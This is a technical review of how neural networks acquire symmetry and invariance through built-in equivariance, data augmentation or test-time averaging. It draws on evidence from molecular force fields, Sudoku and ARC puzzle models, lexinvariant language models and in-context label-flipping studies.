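Networks trained with augmentation alone nearly matched the accuracy of those with shared weights, but learned separate features for each orientation. Their invariance also deteriorated quickly when the pictures came from a different distribution. The penalty largely fixed both problems but reduced accuracy.

Moskalev and colleagues use a linear network, f(x) = Wx, to explain the loss of accuracy. Minimizing the penalty alone shrinks W's response to the difference x − gx without strengthening its response to anything else. In their experiments, nonlinear networks also became less sensitive to all kinds of changes in the input, including those that distinguish one digit from another. They set the penalty high enough to reach a similarity of 0.95, so a weaker penalty might reduce accuracy less.

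*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) shows that shared weights, augmentation and a penalty all have the same best solutions under squared error when the network has no nonlinear steps. But the penalty adds other points where the gradient is zero, which could slow training.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Exact for every input | Special layers, cheap for permutations but often expensive for rotations |
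| Canonicalization | Exact if all versions of an input have the same standard form | One pass, plus finding the standard form |
| Frame averaging | Exact if the frame transforms with the input | One pass for each transformation in the frame |
| Test-time averaging | Approximate, with 1/k of the removable error left on average | k passes for each prediction |
| Penalty with M transformed copies | None for new inputs | About M + 1 times the training cost, nothing extra afterward |

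### Undoing a permutation inside a transformer

A transformer might learn to canonicalize its input by itself. For example, language models often change their answer when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question. A model that first put the options into a standard order internally would not have this problem. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied an easier version of this task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The model receives a shuffled sequence and an explicit description of the permutation, and has to restore the original order.

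They proved that a decoder-only transformer cannot do this for any permutation that changes the order, whatever its depth and weights. Decoder-only transformers are the standard architecture for language models, and each position in them can use information only from itself and earlier positions. If the original sequence was ABC and the shuffled one is BCA, the A has to move from the last position to the first, but the first position has no access to the last one at any layer.

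The workaround is to add blank positions after the input, one for each item in the sequence. These positions can access everything before them, so two layers are enough to write the restored sequence there. The added tokens can contain anything. Letting every position access later ones also works with two layers, and in an experiment it raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

The proof covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and receives the permutation in a particular format. It also requires the restored sequence to appear in the input positions. A language model that writes the reordered list after the question has additional positions, much like the blank ones, so the theorem does not rule out this approach. Alur and colleagues suggest that extra positions may be one reason intermediate reasoning helps language models, but they did not test this.

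### The case for leaving symmetry to augmentation

The best-known example of a move away from built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 had built-in equivariance, but AlphaFold 3 relies on augmentation instead, as Santos-Escriche and colleagues note. A leading system can therefore do without exact symmetry, though this is not a controlled comparison, because the two versions differ in many other ways.

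Theoretical results on ensembles, which average the predictions of many separately trained networks, also support augmentation. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained with full augmentation is equivariant for every input and at every stage of training. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks don't need to be infinitely wide. Their proof also covers random augmentation and many architectures.

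The reasoning resembles the earlier proof that fully connected networks fail on new symbols. If a transformation changes neither the distribution of the starting weights nor the augmented data, training is equally likely to produce a network and its transformed version. The prediction averaged over all possible starting weights must therefore be equivariant.

The theorems concern the average over all possible networks, while Moskalev and colleagues studied single networks, so their results don't conflict. Individual members of an ensemble can still be far from equivariant, and a finite ensemble only approximates the average. Training and running many networks also takes a lot of computation, and an equivariant ensemble can still make wrong predictions.

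Augmentation also has to cover every class. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common architectures on digits in eight orientations but left out the upright version of one digit. The networks recognized that digit upright much less reliably than the versions included in training, even though they had seen every other digit in all eight. Using more orientations helped because the nearest training examples were then more similar to the missing ones. A network with the rotations built in would have handled the missing orientation automatically.

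### Equivariance at matched compute

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both predicted the motion of 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and collide. With thousands of passes over a small training set, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one.

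With practically unlimited data, however, the equivariant transformer did better at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The fitted test errors for a budget of C operations are

ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

The equivariant model's error is lower by a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest. The two exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the advantage really shrinks as compute grows. To halve its error, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)). But two models with the same theoretical number of operations could differ up to tenfold in actual training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. This could cancel most of the advantage.

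Models of atomic forces now provide much of the evidence on this question. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular structures. All of them pass messages between nearby atoms. They found that the error of each falls roughly as a power of compute:

| Architecture | Exponent | Error reduction from 10 times the compute | Fitted error at 10¹⁷ operations |
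|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% | 0.48 |
| EGNN, equivariant with simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC, uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% | 0.15 |
| eSEN, equivariant with more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% | 0.11 |

The advantage of the symmetric models grows with compute, unlike in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that one should not rely on large models to learn the symmetry from data. They also found that a symmetry penalty, test-time averaging and data augmentation don't change the exponent. The penalty, with five rotated copies per example, multiplied the training compute by six, which amounts to an error about 29 percent higher at equal compute. Test-time averaging lowered the error by a constant factor and soon stopped helping. When they trained for 100 passes on 1 percent of the data, augmentation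 prevented overfitting but only restored the original exponent of about 0.14. They did not test canonicalization or frame averaging.

Symmetry can't explain the whole difference. EGNN and eSEN both respect rotations, yet their exponents are 0.173 and 0.403, so much of the improvement must come from richer features or other design choices. The network without symmetry may also be a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose a simple message-passing design for it because ordinary transformers were unstable when scaled up.

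In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on 4 million molecular structures. They used the same number of arithmetic operations as for a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same data. The transformer's accuracy was competitive, and it was faster in both training and use. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions.

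Bigi and colleagues got similar results with PET, a network that has no built-in rotation symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, a PET model with 730 million parameters had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. On a collection of small molecules, a PET model trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, with roughly the same estimated compute, had lower energy errors on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. PET generally needs more passes because it has to learn the symmetry, but each pass takes less compute.

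These results suggest that a good general-purpose network can match an equivariant one on rotations when it has enough data. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the issue as unsettled and notes that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear after controlling for the number of parameters.

A model can also be accurate without having learned the symmetry exactly. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports equivariance scores above 0.98 for models with built-in rotation symmetry and near 0 for PET and other models without it. The score is evidently strict, since PET is among the most accurate models. The paper recommends training on more rotated copies and using the score to check whether they helped.

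### Why permutations are a different case

Nearly all of this dispute is about rotations. Both transformers from Brehmer and colleagues treat their inputs as an unordered set, and modern force-field models almost always build in permutation symmetry. Bigi and colleagues estimate that covering all rotations of an atom's surroundings takes about 20,000 augmented copies, while covering all orderings of 30 neighbors would take 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³². This comparison probably overstates how hard permutations are to learn, since Tahmasebi and colleagues' formula for simpler estimators does not require covering the whole group.

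Kreiman and colleagues tested this by giving their transformer position markers, which impose an artificial order on the atoms. After training, shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 percent of the model's ordinary error. This result is about reordering atoms rather than renaming symbols, but both involve the same permutation group. They still don't recommend leaving permutation symmetry out, because it is easy to build in.

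## A comparison on Sudoku and ARC puzzles

Researchers have tried relabeled training data, built-in symmetry and relabeling at test time on Sudoku and ARC puzzles. These results are more relevant to renamed symbols than the experiments with rotated molecules. But the networks also differ in size, training settings and amount of data, so we can't tell from their scores alone how much the symmetry contributes.

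### The puzzles and the networks

The Sudoku puzzles come from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). A conventional solving program backtracks from wrong guesses an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times per puzzle in another recent collection. The usual training set has 1,000 puzzles, and the test set has 422,786. No test puzzle is a transformed version of a training puzzle, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. The main ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public evaluation puzzles, and a solver may submit two answers for each test grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

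The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network with 27 million parameters that refines its answer in up to 16 rounds. In each round, a slow module and a fast module repeatedly update an internal state, and the network produces a complete grid from that state. Training compares the grid from every round with the right answer. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. According to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, TRM updates its internal state 18 times in each round before it improves its proposed solution. TRM solved 87.4 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while HRM solved 55 percent.

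Both networks have a separate embedding for every digit or color. Nothing in their design makes the symbols interchangeable, so they have to learn this symmetry from relabeled data.

### Whether HRM trained on permuted digits

Two papers appear to disagree about HRM's Sudoku training. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) says that none of the models it compares uses extensive permutations of the symbols. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) says that HRM's training already included relabeled puzzles.

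Ren and Liu are right. The original description in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* mentions permuting both bands and digits. The program that prepares the data does more. For every copy, it randomly permutes the nine digits, transposes the grid half of the time, and shuffles the bands, the stacks, and the rows and columns within them, so it samples from all 1.2 trillion symmetries of Sudoku.

Freinschlag and colleagues themselves mention that HRM and TRM use 1,000 augmented copies of each puzzle, so they may consider this number small. Each puzzle appears with less than 0.3 percent of the 362,880 digit permutations, but the full training set contains a million random permutations, enough to include about 94 percent of the possible ones at least once. HRM therefore remains sensitive to names because of a weakness in training on relabeled copies, not because those copies were left out.

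### What relabeling at test time revealed

HRM normally attempts each Sudoku in a single pass. Ren and Liu created 9 relabeled copies of each test puzzle, ran the trained HRM on them, and translated the answers back to the original digits. They then took a majority vote among the runs in which HRM signaled that it was finished. Accuracy rose from 55.0 to 73.2 percent.

If HRM had learned the symmetry exactly, every translated answer g⁻¹f(gx) would equal f(x), and the vote would change nothing. Whenever the vote corrects an answer, at least one relabeling must have produced a different grid. HRM gave inconsistent answers on at least 18.2 percent of the test puzzles. The true share is probably larger, because the vote can also leave a wrong answer in place or replace a right one.

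HRM may still have the same average accuracy for every choice of digits, since random relabeling removes any general reason to treat a 3 differently from a 7. But the network can solve a particular puzzle when a certain clue is a 3 and fail when the same clue is a 7. Comparing average accuracy before and after relabeling would miss this, so one has to compare the answers to individual puzzles.

Ren and Liu found that HRM's internal state often settles near a wrong grid that breaks only a few rules, and may never leave it. Part of the gain from relabeling comes from giving the network another chance to avoid such a grid, but other changes do this too. When Ren and Liu kept the digits the same and combined the answers of 10 versions of the network saved during one training run, accuracy rose by 9.2 points.

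They also tried adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the empty cells filled in:

| Method at test time | Original training | Easier copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| 10 saved versions of the network | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabeled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Before this change, HRM sometimes failed on a puzzle with just one empty cell. Afterward, its internal states followed nearly identical paths on easy puzzles with different digits but the same empty cells, which suggests it was using a more general procedure. But relabeling still added 18.5 points on the hard test puzzles, so the network remained sensitive to digit labels there.

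### A separate slot for every symbol

Freinschlag and colleagues built the symmetry into a network of this type and called it the Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Model (SE-RRM). HRM and TRM store one list of numbers for each cell. SE-RRM stores one list for each combination of cell and symbol, which adds a third dimension to the internal state. At the start, the slot for the digit in a cell contains a vector d, and the other slots contain zeros. The vector d is the same for all digits, while the symbol for an empty cell has its own vector s. In a 4×4 Sudoku, which uses only four digits, the slots look like this:

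| Cell | Slot for 1 | Slot for 2 | Slot for 3 | Slot for 4 | Slot for "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 3 | 0 | 0 | d | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a 1 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s |

Each layer then performs three steps:

1. Attention across cells relates the slot for a symbol to the slots for the same symbol in all other cells. This could reveal, for example, that a row already contains a 3.
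2. Attention across symbols relates the slots within one cell. This could reveal that only one digit is still possible there.
3. A small network processes each slot separately, with the same weights for all of them.

Finally, the network converts each slot to a single score and picks the highest-scoring symbol in each cell. Swapping two digits in the input swaps their slots, and because all slots share the same weights, it also swaps those digits in the answer. Attention across symbols plays the same role as the sum over symbols in the simple equivariant layer described earlier.

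The extra dimension makes attention more expensive. An ordinary network compares 81² = 6,561 pairs of cells in a 9×9 Sudoku. With nine digits and the symbol for an empty cell, SE-RRM compares

10 × 81² + 81 × 10² = 73,710

pairs of slots, or about 11 times as many. It partly makes up for this with its small size of 2 million parameters.

Some ARC rules, such as "paint red objects blue", depend on specific colors, so perfect symmetry between colors would be a mistake. SE-RRM therefore learns a vector for each color in each puzzle. These vectors start out identical, which makes the colors interchangeable at first, but training can make the vectors different.

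Freinschlag and colleagues trained the Sudoku networks only on 9×9 puzzles but also tested them on other sizes. The ARC scores for HRM and TRM come from those models' original papers.

| Test | HRM | TRM | SE-RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Sudoku, solved | 63.5% | 71.9% | 93.7% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, solved | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 16×16 Sudoku, solved | cannot run | cannot run | 0% |
| 16×16 Sudoku, empty cells filled correctly | cannot run | cannot run | 52.0% |
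| 25×25 Sudoku, solved | cannot run | cannot run | 0% |
| 25×25 Sudoku, empty cells filled correctly | cannot run | cannot run | 31.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 7.1% |

HRM and TRM can't process the larger grids because they have no embeddings for the new symbols. SE-RRM can process them and does much better than random guessing, which would get about 6 percent of the cells right in a 16×16 grid and 4 percent in a 25×25 grid. But it didn't completely solve any of the 258 larger puzzles.

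HRM and TRM may fail on 4×4 grids because of how they represent positions. Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the cause, since both were trained on the digits 1 to 4. Both treat the grid as one long sequence, in which the next cell down is nine places away in a 9×9 grid but four places away in a 4×4 grid. SE-RRM encodes rows and columns separately, so the next cell down is always one row away. The 4×4 result therefore does not isolate the effect of symbol symmetry.

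On ARC-AGI-1, the scores of SE-RRM and TRM differ by far less than the statistical uncertainty of about 5 points in each score. But SE-RRM used only the 8 rotations and reflections of each puzzle, while TRM used 1,000 augmented copies, including recolored ones. SE-RRM's built-in symmetry replaced the recolored copies without a measurable loss of accuracy.

### Other explanations for the gap on Sudoku

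SE-RRM also differs from TRM in its number of layers, learning rate, batch size and length of training. In addition, TRM learns when to stop refining an answer, while SE-RRM stops at random during training, with a 5 percent chance after each round. Freinschlag and colleagues exchanged some of these settings between the two models:

| Settings for 9×9 Sudoku | TRM | SE-RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own settings | 71.9% | 93.7% |
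| TRM's settings, but with random stopping | 79.4% | 68.4% |
| SE-RRM's settings | 0% | 93.7% |
| SE-RRM's settings, but with TRM's position encoding | not tested | 95.4% |

TRM is 11 points ahead of SE-RRM with TRM's settings and random stopping, but it does not learn to solve any puzzles with SE-RRM's settings. The original gap of 22 points therefore depends heavily on the settings and does not measure the value of symmetry. The two models' best versions in the table differ by 16 points. TRM's 87.4 percent comes from another version, one that has no attention, which reduces the gap further but works for only one grid size.

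In a more specific test, giving every digit its own embedding in SE-RRM lowered accuracy only from 93.7 to 89.7 percent, so exact symmetry adds about 4 points in this network. This difference probably understates the value of the design, because the modified network still has a slot for each symbol and shares all its other weights across those slots.

The results on ARC-AGI-1 are similarly hard to interpret. TRM scored 32.3 percent with SE-RRM's settings, and changing its architecture to SE-RRM raised the score to 45.3 percent. But those settings had lowered TRM's score by 12.3 points, so most of the gain made up for that loss.

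### Relabeling and identifiers on ARC

HRM's ARC procedure has five steps, which TRM largely follows:

1. Split each puzzle into separate pairs of input and output grids. The training data include the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test grids.
2. Create 1,000 versions of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recoloring the grids.
3. Give every version an identifier with its own learned embedding.
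4. Train the network to predict an output grid from an input grid and an identifier.
5. Solve 1,000 versions of each test grid, undo the transformations, and submit the two most common answers.

The network never receives the solved examples together with the test grid, so it can't use in-context learning to find the rule. It has to store the rule during training, partly in the identifier's embedding. As in Hu and colleagues' network, giving each recolored version its own identifier avoids contradictory training examples, but it also reduces the pressure to learn a rule that works for any colors.

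ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, examined this procedure in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Training on 300 augmented copies per puzzle worked nearly as well as training on 1,000, and training on only 30 gave a score within 4 percent of the maximum. The number of copies in training mattered more than the number of votes at test time. The experiments did not separate recoloring from rotations and reflections, so we can't tell from them how many recolored copies the network needs.

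ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560. It still scored 31 percent, down from 41, so most of its success came from training on the solved examples of the puzzles it was later tested on. The special architecture mattered less, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM when it used the same repeated refinement.

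Even without refinement, an ordinary transformer trained on HRM's augmented data matched Liao and Gu's network with built-in symmetries on ARC-AGI-1. Augmentation can therefore compete with built-in symmetry on this benchmark, but the transformer had an advantage because it learned from hundreds of puzzles, while Liao and Gu trained a new network on each puzzle alone.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM relies on the identifiers. They took one trained version of the network and changed only the identifiers at test time:

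| Identifier | Puzzles solved with one answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 40.00% |
| The same blank identifier for every puzzle | 0% |
| A random wrong identifier | 0% |

The result follows largely from the procedure. An input grid alone is rarely enough to determine which rule to apply, and the identifier is the network's only other source of information. The test shows that the network cannot solve a new puzzle from its examples without further training. It does not show that TRM memorized the answers, since it never trained on them.

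### How much voting helps

Roye-Azar and colleagues also compared TRM's usual vote over 1,000 versions with a single pass on the original grid. The single pass solved 29.25 percent of the puzzles, so voting added 10.75 percentage points. This seems to conflict with ARC Prize's conclusion that augmentation at test time had little effect on HRM.

ARC Prize mainly studied how HRM's score changed as the number of votes decreased, while Roye-Azar and colleagues compared 1,000 votes with none. Both results can be right if the first few votes provide most of the benefit. Ren and Liu's large gain from just 9 relabeled Sudokus makes this plausible, and averaging predictions over random transformations has similarly diminishing returns. The models also differed, and ARC Prize allowed two answers per test grid while Roye-Azar and colleagues counted only one. Testing both models with the same numbers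 of votes would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

Voting helps TRM, which means that its answers depend on the version of the puzzle, as HRM's do on Sudoku. But the ARC versions combine new colors with rotations, reflections and shifts, and each version has its own learned identifier, so the 10.75-point benefit can't be attributed to color names alone.

### Sudoku without relabeled training data

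Relabeling is less important when the training set already contains millions of different puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network with 13.6 million parameters on the full Sudoku-Extreme training set of about 3.8 million puzzles. The network solved 98.4 percent of the test puzzles without symmetry augmentation or built-in symbol symmetry. In the same study, HRM reached 50.0 percent and TRM 87.4 percent. A network without recurrence reached only 18.3 percent, so training on many different puzzles is not enough by itself.

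Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested training without augmentation on only 1,000 puzzles. Their network has 800,000 parameters and works with a list of the digits still possible in each cell. At every step, it removes digits it predicts are impossible. If this does not finish the puzzle, the program picks a cell at random and tries the digit the network scores highest there. The program starts again when the network detects a contradiction, and stops if it reaches a step limit.

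When trained on permuted, rotated and reflected puzzles, this system solved 99.988 percent of the test puzzles and gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. Without this augmentation in training, it still solved 96.54 percent but got the other 3.46 percent wrong. Augmentation therefore mainly made the system more reliable.

The 96.54 percent figure still depends on augmentation at test time. Before each step, the program applies a random symmetry to the partly solved puzzle and undoes it afterward. When Davis and colleagues also removed this test-time augmentation, the system solved only 31.6 percent of the puzzles, because the network had memorized its training set. Random transformations during the search can make up for much of what the network failed to learn, but they don't prevent wrong answers nearly as well as augmented training does. With all 3.8 million training puzzles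 and no augmentation in training, the same network solved 99.994 percent.

Davis and colleagues also tested current general-purpose language models, which solved 44 to 68 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without special training. The language models in HRM's original comparison had solved almost none.

### Mazes and arbitrary labels

The same networks have also learned to find shortest paths through 30×30 mazes, where relabeling is a poor choice because walls, starting points and goals are not interchangeable. When Freinschlag and colleagues forced SE-RRM to treat these symbols as interchangeable, it solved no mazes. With a separate embedding for each symbol, it solved 88.8 percent.

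Davis and colleagues found that adding rotations and reflections to the training data lowered TRM's best accuracy from 91.9 to 21.3 percent, even though these transformations preserve shortest paths. HRM improved slightly, from 82.2 to 84.6 percent, but needed about three times as many training steps. Training was generally unstable, which may explain part of TRM's drop.

The labels may be another cause. A maze can have millions of equally short paths, but the training data include only one. If the program that generated the data tends to turn right when two paths are equally short, the reflected mazes train the network to turn left. The measurements fit this explanation. TRM, trained without reflected mazes, reproduced the exact path in the data for 84.5 percent of the test mazes. HRM, trained with them, did so for only 16.7 percent, although it found a shortest path for 84.6 percent.

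Davis and colleagues trained their own network on up to 512 randomly chosen shortest paths per maze. It reached 99.8 percent accuracy, compared with 99.0 percent when trained on one path per maze.

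## Keeping the useful information in names

Names in most text and code carry useful information that a model fully invariant to renaming can't use. A programmer who calls a variable "total" probably wants to add something up, and the label "positive" is a strong hint about which reviews belong under it. Sudoku is an exception, because a solver loses nothing by ignoring which digit is which.

Suppose a model has to complete programs, half of which add up a list while the other half count its items. The unfinished programs differ only in the name of one variable, "total" or "count", and the name fits the program's purpose 90 percent of the time. A model that uses the name can be right 90 percent of the time. A model that treats the two names as interchangeable is right half the time. Its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit instead of 0.47, so ignoring the name costs 0.53 bits per program.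 In general, the smallest possible cost is the conditional mutual information

I(answer; names | structure)

which measures how much the names reveal about the answer to someone who already has the structure. In Sudoku it is zero. But if the model later has to complete programs in which the name fits only 10 percent of the time, trusting names lowers its accuracy to 10 percent, while the invariant model still gets half of them right.

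### Language models without a fixed vocabulary

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, took invariance to its extreme. They call a language model lexinvariant if it gives a text the same probability as every consistent relabeling of it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every permutation π of the vocabulary

For example, "a big banana" must be exactly as likely as "e cop cekeke". Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed token embeddings of an ordinary language model with random ones:

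1. Draw a new random vector for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Use a token's vector wherever the token occurs in the current training sequence.
3. Compare the network's output with the same vectors to predict the next token.
4. Draw new vectors for the next sequence.

All the vectors come from the same distribution, so permuting the tokens makes no difference on average.

A language with only two texts, "ababab" and "babbbb", which are equally common, shows what a lexinvariant model loses. After "aba", an ordinary model can be certain that the next letter is b. A lexinvariant model must allow that someone may have swapped the letters, which would turn "babbbb" into "abaaaa", so a and b are equally likely. After "abab", only one possibility remains, and the two models agree from then on.

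The same thing happens in any language, but more slowly. The lexinvariant version of a model p averages its probabilities over all d! permutations of the d tokens. One permutation leaves the text unchanged, so the average is at least p(text)/d!. The lexinvariant model therefore needs at most log₂(d!) more bits than p to encode the whole text, however long it is. For an alphabet of 128 characters, the limit is about 716 bits, or 1.4 bits per character in a text of 512 characters and 0.07 in a text of 10,000. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit is over 430,000 bits, which is too loose to be informative for short texts.

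Huang and colleagues proved a related result about the predictions themselves. The average difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, added up over all tokens, is at most ε with high probability once the text has about

d/ε⁴

tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the difference can thus take about 16 times as much text. The proof relies on the fact that a new token usually either helps to identify the right permutation or is about equally likely under all the plausible ones. In the second case, it doesn't matter which permutation is right.

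The experiments used transformers with 150 million parameters, trained on sequences of 512 tokens. With characters as tokens, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model, a difference of about 0.76 bits per character. Near the start of a text, the gap in perplexity was about nine times the ordinary model's average. The gap narrowed faster on computer code than on Wikipedia articles, probably because code has a more rigid structure. It narrowed much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, since few of those tokens occur more than once in such a short text.

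The model's internal state also contains information about which letter each character stands for. Huang and colleagues gave the model English text in which they had replaced each lowercase letter with another character, and trained a small separate network to read the original letters from the model's final layer. By the end of the sequence, the recovered mapping was 99.6 percent correct on average. Identifying the characters is apparently not enough for the model to match an ordinary one, perhaps because it must also apply its knowledge of English spelling to vectors that change every time.

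### What the lexinvariant model gains

Losing fixed meanings can help with tasks that depend only on the context. In one test, the model received a short list of symbol pairs and had to look up the partner of a given symbol. The researchers drew the symbols either uniformly from the vocabulary or in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text:

| Training data | Ordinary model, uniform symbols | Lexinvariant model, uniform symbols | Ordinary model, natural frequencies | Lexinvariant model, natural frequencies |
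|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text, characters | 48.5% | 91.8% | 72.8% | 91.0% |
| Wikipedia, characters | 38.3% | 59.7% | 75.6% | 63.5% |
| Code, 32,000 tokens | 4.3% | 80.2% | 59.3% | 78.5% |

The ordinary model did far worse when symbols were sampled uniformly, which included many that it rarely encountered in training. When symbols were sampled at their natural frequencies, it beat the lexinvariant model in one case. Part of the lexinvariant model's advantage therefore comes from handling rare symbols. The ordinary model may also benefit from guessing common letters.

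Huang and colleagues don't recommend full lexinvariance for practical use, because the context would have to establish the meaning of every word and supply all the necessary facts.

### Reversing the meaning of labels

Ordinary language models have the opposite problem. As in the flipped-label test described earlier, they may stick to a word's usual meaning when the context gives it a new one. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. The prompts contained up to eight demonstrations, with labels that were either correct or systematically swapped. In the sentiment tasks, for example, swapping meant that positive reviews were labeled NEG and negative ones POS.

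The paper concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels, because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every experiment. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. The two always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model. The paper's accuracy figures are more informative. With two labels, every answer that doesn't match the true label matches the reversed one. Averaged over the eight models, the shares for short film reviews were:

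| Demonstrations | Answers matching the reversed label, correct demonstrations | Answers matching the reversed label, reversed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |
| 8 | 9% | 42% |

The first column of percentages shows ordinary mistakes. With one reversed demonstration, the models made hardly more mistakes, but with eight, the share of answers that followed the new labels ranged from 18 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to 63 percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The average was still rising at eight demonstrations, so eight may be too few.

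The prompts also kept the instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. A model that gives the usual label is following this instruction, so the test measures both whether the model can learn a new meaning and how it resolves the conflict between the instruction and the reversed labels. Consistent with this, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 used the reversed labels 53 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the base version.

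### Symbols with misleading meanings

A prompt can also state the new meanings. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave language models a table that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, then asked for a sum. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The right answer was 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, not "Paris".

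They used the same five sums with increasingly misleading symbols and ran each prompt ten times, for 50 answers per model and type of symbol:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letter strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that form a request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
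| Words that form a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always attempted the sum rather than answering the sentence, but it often got the sum wrong. Meaningful symbols can therefore interfere with a task even when a model has correctly identified it. The reported scores for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in four of the five rows, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so the table may contain an error.

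The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Even then, o1 was nearly unaffected. De Leeuw and colleagues concede that phrases such as "answer in one word" may test something other than symbol manipulation. A model could reasonably take this phrase as an instruction and might then skip the written steps it needs for the sum.

### Overriding expectations about pictures

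Demonstrations work better when they only have to direct a model to the right evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models that process both pictures and text. They edited photographs to contradict common expectations, for example by giving a peacock three legs. Without demonstrations, a model may answer that the peacock has two legs because peacocks normally do. The animal's identity plays the same role here as a familiar name.

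The tests covered counting legs, naming colors and shapes, and judging directions and positions. The demonstrations included both edited and ordinary pictures, with the possible answers balanced. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Edited pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

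Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to edited pictures. When the researchers shuffled the answers in 32 demonstrations of simpler tasks, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 57.5 percent, but a 2-billion-parameter model stayed at about 63 percent. The small model seems to have made little use of the demonstrated answers.

Ignoring the animal's identity lowered accuracy when the expected number of legs was correct. In the leg-counting task, demonstrations raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 32.6 points on edited pictures but lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones. In a separate experiment without demonstrations, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the model's image representation that encoded the animal's identity. This raised accuracy on the mixture of edited and ordinary pictures from 32.1 to 46.3 percent,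 while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2 percent. On ordinary pictures alone, blocking the identity lowered accuracy from 68.2 to 63.5 percent.

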